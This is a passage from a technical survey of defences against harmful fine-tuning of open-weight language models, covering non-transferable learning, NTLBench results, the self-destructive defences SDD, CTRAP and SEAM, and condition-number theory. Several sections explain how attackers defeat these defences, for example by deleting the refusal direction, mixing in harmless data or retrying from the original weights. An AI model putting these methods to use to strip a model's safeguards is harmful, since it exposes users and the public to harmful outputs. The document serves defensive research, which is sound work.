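A model's features distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fitted a direction in the activations of 12 models using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Without refitting, the same direction separated two other sets of harmful requests from harmless ones, with average scores between 0.961 and 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An NTL method that pushes harmful and harmless features apart would therefore start from a model that already separates them well.

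Separating the requests does not by itself make a model refuse, however, since a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it.

### When both domains contain the same requests

Suppose a trainer applies the original NTL method to alignment data and harmful data that share their requests, and reads the features at the last token of each request. The model computes these features before it sees any of the answer, so they are identical in the two domains whatever the weights are. The MMD between them is zero, and so is $L_{\text{dis}}$, the term that multiplies the target loss. The full objective becomes

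$$L_{\text{ntl}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha\, L_A \cdot 0) = L_S$$

which is ordinary safety alignment. The harmful data have no effect on training.

Other methods that rely on the input have the same problem. UNTL's domain classifier would receive identical features from both domains, so if the domains were the same size, its average loss could not fall below $\ln 2$, about 0.69. H-NTL has to predict the domain from an input's style, but here the style of a request does not indicate which answer follows it.

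The best reply is to treat the answer as part of the input. A language model predicts the $t$-th token of an answer from the request and the earlier answer tokens, $(x, y_{<t})$. Once one answer has begun "I can't" and another "Wait until", the model's input differs between them, so its features can differ too. RepNoise already takes this approach, since it acts only on tokens that the safe and harmful answers do not share. The features cannot differ when the model predicts the first answer token, because it does so from the request alone.

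Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, give this reply a theoretical basis. They define an aligned distribution $D^+$ and an unaligned distribution $D^-$ over pairs of requests and answers. For harmful requests, $D^+$ contains refusals and $D^-$ contains complying answers. They prove that several common alignment losses, when fully minimised, measure how far apart the two distributions are. For KTO, a method that trains on answers labelled good or bad, the result is

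$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta^*) = 1 - D_{\text{TV}}(D^+ \,\Vert\, D^-)$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If 100 harmful requests each appear once with a refusal and once with a complying answer, the distance between the two sets of requests is 0. The distance between the two sets of request–answer pairs is 1, because no pair appears in both.

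*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) gives experimental evidence that answers alone can distinguish the domains. It compares pairs of training runs that used the same harmful requests and harmless examples, with complying answers to the harmful requests in one run and fixed refusals in the other. In a test with 98 newly written harmful requests, a score computed from the change in weights rose with the proportion of complying answers for all four base models. The score stayed much lower in the matching runs with refusals. This shows that the two kinds of training change the weights differently, but it does not show that a defender can block one kind.

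### How close NTL is to preference training

The definitions used by Haldar and colleagues also make it possible to compare plain NTL with DPO, which many developers already use for safety alignment. DPO gives each answer a reward,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = b \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $b$ is a scaling factor. Let $y_w$ be a refusal and $y_l$ a complying answer to the same request. With $\lambda = 1$, the plain NTL objective is then

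$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{src}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} = -\tfrac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big] + \text{constant}$$

so minimising it means widening the average gap between the two rewards. DPO minimises $-\ln\sigma$ of the same gap, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Widening the gap from 0 to 5 lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.007, and widening it from 5 to 10 gains less than 0.007 more. Plain NTL gains equally from both changes, which is why it can diverge.

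On paired data, DPO is close to plain NTL with a built-in limit. Haldar and colleagues treat DPO as theoretically equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI and Meta had used that method on models whose refusals were removed by the fine-tuning attacks of 2023, so a defence's resemblance to the NTL objective is no evidence that it will survive fine-tuning. Haldar and colleagues link greater separation with resistance to jailbreak prompts, but these leave the model's weights unchanged.

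An attacker who can change the weights may be able to undo the separation easily. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues disabled a model's refusals by deleting a single direction from its activations. It also reports that Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around an ability, and that removing the wrapper restores the original behaviour. Separating the features of answers would have to change more of the network than a single direction or a thin wrapper to be useful against fine-tuning.

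### Failing on the target and refusing

An image classifier can satisfy NTL by giving every target image the same label. A language model, however, should answer a harmful request with a coherent refusal. A high loss on harmful data makes complying answers unlikely but does not determine what the model writes instead. In an early trial of the plain objective by Rosati and colleagues, the model stopped producing coherent text during the attack.

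Targeted NTL methods train a model towards a chosen wrong output, but some of the outputs used for images make little sense for text. Shifting every token to the next one in the vocabulary, as DSO shifts labels, would produce nonsense. SOPHON's version with equal probabilities conflicts with refusing at the first answer token, where the two domains share the same context. Suppose that the trainer uses cross-entropy for both terms and gives the target a weight of $\lambda$. The prediction with the lowest total loss is

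$$p^* = \frac{\delta_{\text{refusal}} + \lambda U}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\delta_{\text{refusal}}$ puts all the probability on the refusal's first token and $U$ spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. With $\lambda = 1$, about half of all answers to harmful requests would begin with a random token. SOPHON's inverse cross-entropy avoids this conflict, because it only lowers the probability of the complying token and lets the refusal take its place.

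Using refusals as the target output solves the problem of coherence but adds no protection, because the source term already trains the model to refuse harmful requests, as ordinary safety alignment does. To add protection, the defender has to train refusals in situations that ordinary alignment does not cover. Tamirisa and colleagues did this in TAR by rewarding refusals after simulated harmful training, though the gain was small. A defender could also train the model to switch to a refusal after the opening words of a complying answer.

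Alignment data may even help a model answer harmful requests. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an unaligned model on SST2 and found that it could not answer harmful requests meaningfully. A model first trained on alignment data tended to have a higher harmful score after the same fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues explain that alignment data teach a model to write complete, reasonable answers as well as to refuse. This writing skill transfers from the source to the target, so an NTL method would have to block its use in harmful answers while keeping it for refusals.

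### Harmful data that the defender has not seen

Target-specified NTL needs examples from the target domain, but a defender can't know which examples an attacker will use. RepNoise, for instance, failed against harmful requests from a different collection.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model comply with harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies this effect using harmless examples that an aligned model would at first refuse to answer. When the researchers kept the underlying examples and answers the same but reworded the requests to provoke stronger refusals, the fine-tuned models became more harmful. One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused ordinary requests about as often as it had before fine-tuning (3.5 per cent of 200 requests, compared with 3.0 per cent). A moderation filter would pass such data, and a defender collecting harmful examples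 for the target domain would probably leave it out.

Source-only NTL does not need target data and usually uses source images with an altered style instead. Changing the style of a harmless request leaves it harmless, so the technique offers no obvious way to generate harmful requests.

A stronger reply is that different kinds of harm share something inside the model, so a limited set of examples could represent the rest. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models use one mechanism across types of harm. One experiment compared ordinary models with pruned versions, which had some weights deleted, after one pass of fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset. The table shows how harmful their responses to HEX-PHI requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

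| Model | Ordinary | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 |

Pruning helped all three models, but the largest one least. The experiment is also a mild test, because an attacker using harmful data would directly train the model to comply with harmful requests.

Harmful fine-tuning is effective largely because training on a few harmful examples makes a model comply with many other harmful requests. Neither of the survey's pairs of source and target describes this kind of transfer. In their own survey, Huang and colleagues set out two possible goals for a defence. One is to make harmful data impossible to learn from, as MLAC and TAR try to do. The other is to let the model learn the attacker's examples perfectly but keep refusing every other harmful request. In NTL terms, the second goal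 treats the attacker's data as the source domain and all other harmful requests as the target. Huang and colleagues knew of no successful attempt at this second goal.

### The design of NTLBench

To compare NTL methods under the same conditions, Hong and colleagues built NTLBench, a benchmark that covers nine image datasets, five families of network and 15 attacks. It can run more than 40,000 combinations. The five methods it compares are the original NTL, CUTI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain, a 2024 method that also maximises the loss on target images.

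For the published results, Hong and colleagues used one network design, VGG-13, and trained it for up to 50 passes. They tried five values around each method's original settings and chose the best by an overall score,

$$\text{OA} = \frac{\text{SA} + (100 - \text{TA})}{2}$$

where SA and TA are source and target accuracy in per cent, measured before any attack. On ten classes, a network that guesses at random would score 50, so a middling score may mean that the network is useless on both domains.

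Averaged over the nine datasets, an ordinary classifier had a source accuracy of 83.0 per cent and a target accuracy of 43.0 per cent. The NTL methods lowered target accuracy to between 10.4 and 18.1 per cent but also lowered source accuracy to between 69.6 and 79.0 per cent. CUTI-domain had the best overall score. Some methods lost most of their source accuracy on harder datasets. On DomainNet, source accuracy was 45.6 per cent for an ordinary classifier, 7.6 per cent for the original NTL and 0.8 per cent for CUPI-domain.

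### Fine-tuning on target data

Hong and colleagues ran all their attacks on the CIFAR and STL images, using 10 per cent of the training set for up to 50 passes. The attack closest to harmful fine-tuning fine-tunes the network on labelled target images. The attacker trains either the whole network or only its last layer, with or without first resetting that layer to random weights. Each cell in the table gives source accuracy, then target accuracy, in per cent.

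| Method | No attack | Last layer | Last layer, after reset | Whole network | Whole network, after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9, 9.9 | 64.2, 10.2 | 33.9, 9.6 | 13.9, 17.6 | 23.9, 37.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1, 10.7 | 38.0, 10.6 | 30.2, 9.7 | 10.1, 8.8 | 13.3, 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 87.2, 9.9 | 87.1, 10.0 | 19.1, 9.7 | 84.7, 53.3 | 19.0, 10.4 |
| SOPHON | 69.5, 24.8 | 70.5, 24.5 | 21.6, 16.8 | 68.0, 72.9 | 59.0, 68.5 |
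| CUPI-domain | 86.0, 11.3 | 78.6, 11.0 | 21.8, 12.1 | 51.9, 58.4 | 41.2, 53.1 |

Training only the last layer had almost no effect, which suggests that the restrictions extended deeper into the networks. Training the whole network broke most of the restrictions. SOPHON, the only one of the five methods designed to resist this attack, ended with the highest target accuracy, 72.9 per cent. An ordinary classifier that had never been trained on target images scored 65.7 per cent.

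The comparison may be unfair to SOPHON. Hong and colleagues chose its settings by performance before the attack, but SOPHON is designed to perform badly after it. They also note that SOPHON needs an extremely high number of training passes, and the benchmark allowed at most 50. SOPHON's target accuracy before the attack was 24.8 per cent, much higher than in the earlier experiments by Deng and colleagues. However, target accuracy in those experiments also rose above 75 per cent when the attacker used certain optimisers.

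The original NTL and CUTI-domain appear to resist better, but their networks collapsed during the attack. When the attacker trained the whole original NTL network without a reset, its source accuracy fell from 83.9 to 13.9 per cent and its target accuracy reached only 17.6 per cent, leaving it almost useless on both domains. This collapse is not reliable protection, because resetting the last layer before training raised target accuracy to 37.8 per cent. For H-NTL, the attack worked much better without the reset.

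Other attacks on the same networks show that the target task was still recoverable despite the collapse. Hong and colleagues tried six methods of source-free domain adaptation, which adapts a network to a new domain using unlabelled images and none of the original training data. The next table compares the highest target accuracy from each kind of attack, including TransNTL, which uses only source data.

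| Method | Source data | Labelled target data | Unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |

Against CUTI-domain, an attacker without labels reached 63.8 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning with labels reached only 15.9 per cent. An attacker who has labels can always ignore them, so the lower figure reflects a poor choice of attack more than a strong defence. The published results cover different choices of which layers to train but not a range of learning rates, and a different rate might have prevented the collapse to 15.9 per cent. They also do not include a comparison with a new network trained on the same target images, which Deng and colleagues use to judge whether a protected network still has any value to an attacker.

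### Tests on language models

Hong and colleagues argue for their claim about language models but do not test it, since NTLBench contains only image classifiers. The closest direct test predates their survey. The RepNoise paper included a plain NTL baseline, a reduced version of the original method, which gave little protection except against the mildest attack. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the full NTL objective, CUTI-domain or H-NTL as a defence of a language model's refusals.

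## Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful data wants it to comply with harmful requests and still be capable enough to answer them well. Most defences try to prevent compliance. In 2025, three teams proposed defences that let the attacker lower the loss on harmful data but cause that training to ruin the model's general ability. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call this strategy self-destruction and contrast it with "anchoring", which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. MLAC's inventors had used the term "self-destructing models" in 2022, but MLAC blocked one task and left the rest of the model working.

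Deliberate collapse is compatible with the immunisation conditions. Incoherent text is not harmful, so a collapsed model never exceeds the harmfulness threshold. The stability condition concerns only the model's ability before anyone fine-tunes it.

### A step that lowers one loss and raises the other

Suppose that a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, with harmful loss $h$ and harmless loss $b$:

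$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-4)^2, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-v)^2$$

The model complies with harmful requests when $u$ is near 4, and handles ordinary text well when $u$ and $v$ are close together. The developer releases it at $u=1$, $v=0$. There the harmful gradient is $g_h = (-3,0)$ and the harmless gradient is $g_b = (1,-1)$. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ on harmful data changes the harmless loss by about

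$$\Delta b \approx -\eta\, g_h\cdot g_b$$

The dot product is −3, so the harmless loss rises. The table shows what happens with $\eta = 0.5$.

| Training | $u$, $v$ | Harmful loss | Harmless loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 step on harmful data | 2.5, 0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 steps on harmful data | 4.0, 0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 steps on the sum of both losses | 3.7, 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

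Training on harmful data alone pulls $u$ away from $v$ and ruins the model. An attacker who adds harmless data moves both parameters together and gets a model that is both harmful and capable. The attacks of 2023 produced harmful and capable versions of real models too, so a self-destructive defence has to make such weights hard to reach from the released ones.

### SDD and irrelevant answers

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a looser goal for safety alignment, in which a model need not refuse harmful requests as long as it does not give harmful answers. A model too damaged to follow any instruction meets this goal.

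Self-degraded defence (SDD) prepares for this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues took requests in 14 categories from BeaverTails and paired each with a randomly chosen answer from Alpaca or LIMA, two collections of good answers to harmless requests. For example, a request for help with bullying a child might be followed by a short biography of J.K. Rowling. The researchers used a separate language model to compare each request with its answer, and replaced any answer that was too similar in meaning. The dataset had about 8,000 pairs.

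Harmful fine-tuning makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests and less likely to give its previous answers. A model that used to refuse therefore loses its refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that if the model used to respond with fluent, informative text, it loses the ability to write such text.

Their derivation does not establish this. It describes the attack as maximising

$$p(y_c \succ y_o\mid x) = \frac{r_c}{r_c+r_o}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}, \quad r_o = \frac{\pi^*(y_o\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)}$$

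where $y_c$ is the complying answer, $y_o$ the original one, $\pi_\theta$ the model and $\pi^*$ an ideal model for the attacker's purpose. As printed, this quantity falls when the model becomes more likely to comply, because $\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$ is in the denominator of $r_c$. A deeper difficulty is that the probabilities depend on the request. Making a biography less likely as an answer to a question about bullying need not make it less likely when someone asks for a biography. An accompanying theorem shows only that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general ability under some conditions in a simplified model, and does not show that SDD creates those conditions.

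Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The share of answers with the worst harm grade reached 80 per cent for the original model and 60 per cent for a TAR model, but stayed at zero for SDD. SDD was weaker on Llama2-7b, which had no safety alignment, and 15 to 21 per cent of answers received the worst grade after the attacks. Many of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/30 or 1/33, which suggests that those tests used only about 30 requests.

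The next table gives accuracy in per cent on MMLU and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The harmless data came from ShareGPT conversations and the harmful data from AdvBench.

| Model | Llama2-7b: MMLU, OpenBookQA | Llama2-7b-chat: MMLU, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9, 31.4 | 46.4, 33.4 |
| SDD | 45.8, 31.8 | 47.0, 33.0 |
| SDD after harmless fine-tuning | 45.9, 32.6 | 49.1, 35.0 |
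| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 25.8, 13.4 | 29.3, 13.8 |

Harmful fine-tuning brought the MMLU accuracy of SDD-defended models close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the comparison does not include the original models after the same fine-tuning, and harsh training can damage an undefended model too. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of fine-tuning attacks, reports that an undefended Qwen3-8B lost about 41 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when the attack settings were chosen only to maximise harmfulness. Some of the damage in SDD's results may therefore come from the fine-tuning alone.

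SDD also makes the released model worse at responding to harmful requests. In one example, when asked about killing someone, it converted a quantity of ginger into teaspoons. A refusal would make clear that the request was the problem, and it could also direct someone asking about self-harm, one of the 14 categories, to help. Before any attack, GPT-4 gave SDD's answers an average harm grade of 2.14 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for the original chat model.

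Chen and colleagues respond with a variant, SDD_reject, whose training answers begin with a fixed statement that the model refuses for ethical reasons and has given an irrational answer. The variant refused explicitly more often than the original and resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that it still adds irrelevant text after the refusal.

### CTRAP and a simulated harmful step

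In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that selectively removing harmful knowledge can't work, because a language model's general ability lets it relearn what the defence removed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 500 harmful examples after applying either RepNoise or negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from harmful answers. Both defences raised the loss on harmful data at first, but after 400 steps it was about as low as without a defence.

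Their alternative is to make the model "unlearn everything" if someone tries to reverse its alignment. They define collapse as predicting one fixed token $e$, such as "error", whatever the preceding text:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta;D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(e\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.001 at every position, this loss is 6.9. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.1. CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", trains the model to have a low collapse loss after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning:

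$$\min_\theta\; \ell(\theta;D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell(\theta;D_{\text{harmful}});\,D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The alignment loss keeps the released model working, while the second term trains it so that a step towards compliance also moves it towards outputting "error". The method simulates this step as Booster does, but with a different goal for the resulting weights. Alignment takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but later fine-tuning jobs need no extra computation.

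Yi and colleagues trained the defence on 5,000 refusals, 5,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 5,000 ordinary conversations. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on other BeaverTails examples, either alone or mixed with SST2. The table gives harmful scores in per cent for Gemma2-9B.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | RepNoise | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 7.1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
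| 300 harmful examples | 43.8 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 2.5 |
| 500 harmful examples | 65.5 | 62.6 | 66.9 | 11.3 |
| SST2, 5% harmful | 4.7 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SST2, 25% harmful | 28.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 | 3.3 |

When all the fine-tuning data was harmful, CTRAP lowered the average score from 34.2 to 10.4 per cent on Llama2-7B and from 22.4 to 1.5 per cent on Qwen2-7B. Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well with CTRAP as without it. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 93.7 per cent with CTRAP and 93.0 per cent without it on SST2, 84.9 and 85.6 per cent on AGNEWS, and 40.7 per cent in both cases on GSM8K.

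These scores are good, but they do not show that the models collapsed. The paper's main results include no capability benchmark after an attack, so a low harmful score could come from a broken model or from one that still refuses. The direct evidence of collapse is a sample answer that begins "There are no" and then repeats "error" hundreds of times. The paper also plots the collapse loss, and the text describes it as rising during harmful fine-tuning and takes this as a sign that the trap has been triggered, but by the formula a triggered trap should make the loss fall.

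The attacks also used only a low learning rate, 1e-5, so they are weak evidence that the defence would protect open-weight models. The defence needs a carefully chosen $\alpha$. With 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2 per cent at $\alpha=0.1$, but 12.2 per cent at 0.01 and 10.8 per cent at 0.5.

### SEAM and opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build the conflict in the two-parameter example into a real model. Their method, SEAM, minimises

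$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

where $g_h$ and $g_b$ are now the gradients of the whole model's loss on harmful and harmless data. The last term is their cosine similarity, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ is the loss on refusals. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the harmful loss at every layer, with a logarithm to restrain it, as in RepNoise.

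Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, so it controls the direction of the damage but not how much damage each step does. Raising the harmful loss compensates for this because the attacker then needs more steps to reduce it, and the extra steps do more damage to the model.

Minimising the cosine requires its own gradient, which involves the Hessian matrices $H_h$ and $H_b$ of the two losses. With $\bar g$ for a gradient scaled to length 1 and $c$ for the cosine,

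$$\nabla c = \frac{H_h\delta_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_b\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad \delta_h = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_h, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_h - c\,\bar g_b$$

The formula needs only the product of each matrix with one vector, and SEAM estimates this by computing the gradient at two nearby points:

$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta+\epsilon\delta)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

In the two-parameter example, moving $u$ from 1 to 1.001 changes the harmless gradient from $(1,-1)$ to $(1.001,-1.001)$. Dividing the change by 0.001 gives $(1,-1)$, which exactly equals $H_b$ times $(1,0)$ because the loss is quadratic. In general, Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, though rounding errors dominate if $\epsilon$ is too small. They use 0.001, and found that 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either harmed the released model or weakened the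 collapse.

The main tests used Llama2-7b, trained with SEAM on 4,000 BeaverTails examples, a GPT-4o refusal for each, and 4,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Each attack fine-tuned this model for 250 steps on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples and was repeated 20 times. The table gives the average harmfulness score, then average accuracy on four benchmarks including MMLU, both in per cent.

| Attacker's learning rate | Original model | SEAM |
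|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0, 51.6 | 5.0, 50.8 |
| 2e-5 | 47.3, 51.7 | 2.6, 47.9 |
| 5e-5 | 77.5, 50.6 | 3.1, 42.7 |
| 8e-5 | 80.4, 49.7 | 5.5, 39.3 |
| 1e-4 | 78.8, 49.8 | 0.2, 25.8 |
| 2e-4 | 79.5, 50.2 | 0.0, 26.6 |

Unlike the SDD paper, the SEAM paper also tests the original model after the same attacks. That model's ability hardly changed, so SEAM caused the collapse. After an attack at a learning rate of 5e-5, the SEAM model still wrote coherent refusals. At 1e-4, it produced strings of common words such as "to", "the" and "and". The opposing gradients appear to cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at 1e-4 gave a harmfulness score of 67.5 per cent and left accuracy at 47.3 per cent.

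Harmless fine-tuning worked almost as well with SEAM as without it. The SEAM model scored 94.4 per cent on SST2, 89.7 on AGNEWS and 17.3 on GSM8K, compared with 94.0, 90.0 and 18.8 for the original model.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 per cent while its accuracy stays above 30 per cent. None of their 11 main attacks on Llama2-7b met both conditions, but three of their other tests did. A SEAM model attacked with categories of harm missing from its training scored 11.7 per cent for harmfulness at the lowest learning rate, with accuracy of 49.7 per cent. Llama3-8b scored 12.6 per cent at a learning rate of 5e-5, with accuracy of 35.5 per cent, and Llama3-3b scored 17.5 per cent at 1e-4, with accuracy of 40.4 per cent. The undefended models had much higher harmfulness scores of 27.1, 78.0 and 77.4 per cent respectively. SEAM also reduced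 accuracy more in the newer models before any attack, lowering Llama3-8b's from 61.5 to 55.2 per cent.

The LoRA attacks did not make the model harmful, and it kept most of its ability, but they are weaker evidence because they were probably badly tuned. They used 10,000 harmful examples but learning rates of only 5e-5 and 1e-4, similar to those for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA works best at much higher rates.

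### Customers with harmful data that they did not intend

In designing Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues allow for customers who include harmful data by accident. Such a customer has more to lose with a self-destructive model, because they may get one that can't do the task they paid for instead of one that no longer refuses harmful requests.

How likely this is depends on the method. For CTRAP, Yi and colleagues say that only a persistent attempt to reverse the alignment triggers the trap, and that the damage builds up gradually. Their tests on wholly harmless data support the first claim. With mixed data, however, they report that the collapse loss follows the same trend as with harmful data, only more slowly, and conclude that the trap was triggered. They give harmful scores for these mixtures but not accuracy on SST2, which would matter most to the customer. Chen and colleagues did not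 test SDD on mixtures.

SEAM did better when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca data containing 1 to 20 per cent harmful examples, at a learning rate of 5e-5. Accuracy stayed between 50.7 and 52.6 per cent, and the harmfulness score never exceeded 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the original model. The figures show almost no loss of ability as the harmful share grows, although Wang and colleagues describe a gradual one. Fine-tuning on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests did no damage. A customer who made an honest mistake would probably receive a working model at these settings, though higher learning rates might give a different result.

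A collapse would at least be easy to notice. An ordinary model can lose its refusals and still score normally on the customer's task, as Huang and colleagues found with SST2, but a customer whose model writes "error" will complain. The provider could then inspect the data and repeat the fine-tuning without the harmful examples.

### What an attacker loses when a model collapses

The main argument for deliberate collapse is that it targets the general ability every attack relies on. A defender who instead removes harmful knowledge has to find all of it, and an attacker can teach it to the model again. A collapsed model is useless for any harmful purpose, including ones the defender did not foresee.

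Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed SEAM model was very hard to repair. Fifty training passes over 10,000 examples, whether harmless, harmful or mixed, raised its accuracy from 24.5 to at most 25.8 per cent. But an attacker with an open-weight model does not need to repair it, because they still have the original download. A collapse wastes one training run, and they can then try again with a lower learning rate or different data. A realistic test would therefore search many settings for the most harmful model whose loss of ability stays within a limit, as *TamperBench* does.

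An attacker can also train on harmless data at the same time, which defeats the defence in the two-parameter example. Wang and colleagues added a harmless loss to the attack at 5e-5. As its weight rose from 0 to 0.2, the harmfulness score rose from 3.1 to 9.4 per cent and accuracy from 42.7 to 44.6. The attack failed by their criterion, but both numbers were moving in the attacker's favour when the test stopped. They leave attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving general ability to future work. Attackers can also train for longer, which Zloczower and colleagues found made SDD and CTRAP models more harmful in every run.

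An attacker can also avoid triggering the collapse by not fine-tuning at all. Wang and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from the model's activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done. This attack succeeded on 98 per cent of harmful requests with SEAM and 99 per cent with the original model. The collapse mechanism gave almost no protection because the attack never follows the harmful gradient. Further training on 500 more varied refusals reduced the success rate with SEAM to 36 per cent.

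## Theory of how far fine-tuning can be slowed, 2025 to 2026

Most defences for open-weight models delay harmful fine-tuning instead of preventing it, and researchers usually estimate the delay by running attacks. According to *TamperBench*, papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that even the best resist only several hundred. A proof that every attack of a given kind needs at least a certain number of steps would be more reliable than these estimates. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to derive such a minimum from the shape of the harmful loss.

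### Curvature and the condition number

The slope of a loss is the amount it changes when a parameter moves slightly, and curvature is how quickly the slope itself changes. A model's loss can curve sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Hessian matrix collects these curvatures. For a bowl-shaped loss, its largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, are the curvatures in the sharpest and flattest directions. The condition number is their ratio:

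$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Take a harmful loss with two parameters:

$$h(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(k u^2 + v^2)$$

The slopes are $ku$ and $v$, the curvatures are $k$ and 1, and the condition number is $k$. The sharp direction, $u$, limits the learning rate, because above $2/k$ each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. At a rate of $1/k$, one step brings $u$ to zero, but each step only multiplies $v$ by $1 - 1/k$. Reducing $v$ to 1 per cent of its starting value takes about 44 steps if $k = 10$ and about 4,600 if $k = 1{,}000$.

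For any loss that curves upwards in every direction, a standard theorem guarantees that gradient descent at a rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ gets at least this close to the best weights $w^*$:

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2$$

This is an upper limit on the remaining error, so training may go faster. In the example with $k = 10$, $v^2$ falls to 1 per cent of its starting value in 22 steps, half the number that the theorem guarantees.

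### A definition of an immunised model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the condition number to define what it means to immunise a model. They analyse a simple attack, linear probing, in which the attacker keeps the released feature extractor fixed and trains only a linear layer on top of it. The extractor multiplies each input by a square matrix $\theta$, and the attacker minimises squared error. The Hessian of the harmful task is then

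$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H$$

where $X_H$ has one row for each harmful input. $H_P$ and $K_P$ are the same quantities for the harmless task. The model counts as immunised if it meets three requirements:

1. $\kappa(H_H(\theta)) \gg \kappa(H_H(I))$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the harmful task is much harder to learn from the extractor's features than from the raw inputs.
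2. $\kappa(H_P(\theta)) \le \kappa(H_P(I))$, so the harmless task is no harder to learn.
3. The model still performs about as well on the harmless task.

These roughly match resistance, trainability and stability among the immunisation conditions. The definition has no counterpart to generalisation because it assumes that the defender knows the attacker's inputs. It also covers only the speed of fine-tuning. If $\theta$ is invertible, the linear layer can undo it exactly, so the attacker can eventually do as well as they could with the raw inputs.

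Suppose there are two inputs, and the Hessians are $K_P = \text{diag}(4,1)$ for the harmless task and $K_H = \text{diag}(1,9)$ for the harmful one. Their condition numbers are 4 and 9. An extractor that doubles the second input changes the Hessians to $\text{diag}(4,4)$ and $\text{diag}(1,36)$. The harmless condition number falls to 1 and the harmful one rises to 36, which raises the number of steps in the earlier calculation from 40 to 164.

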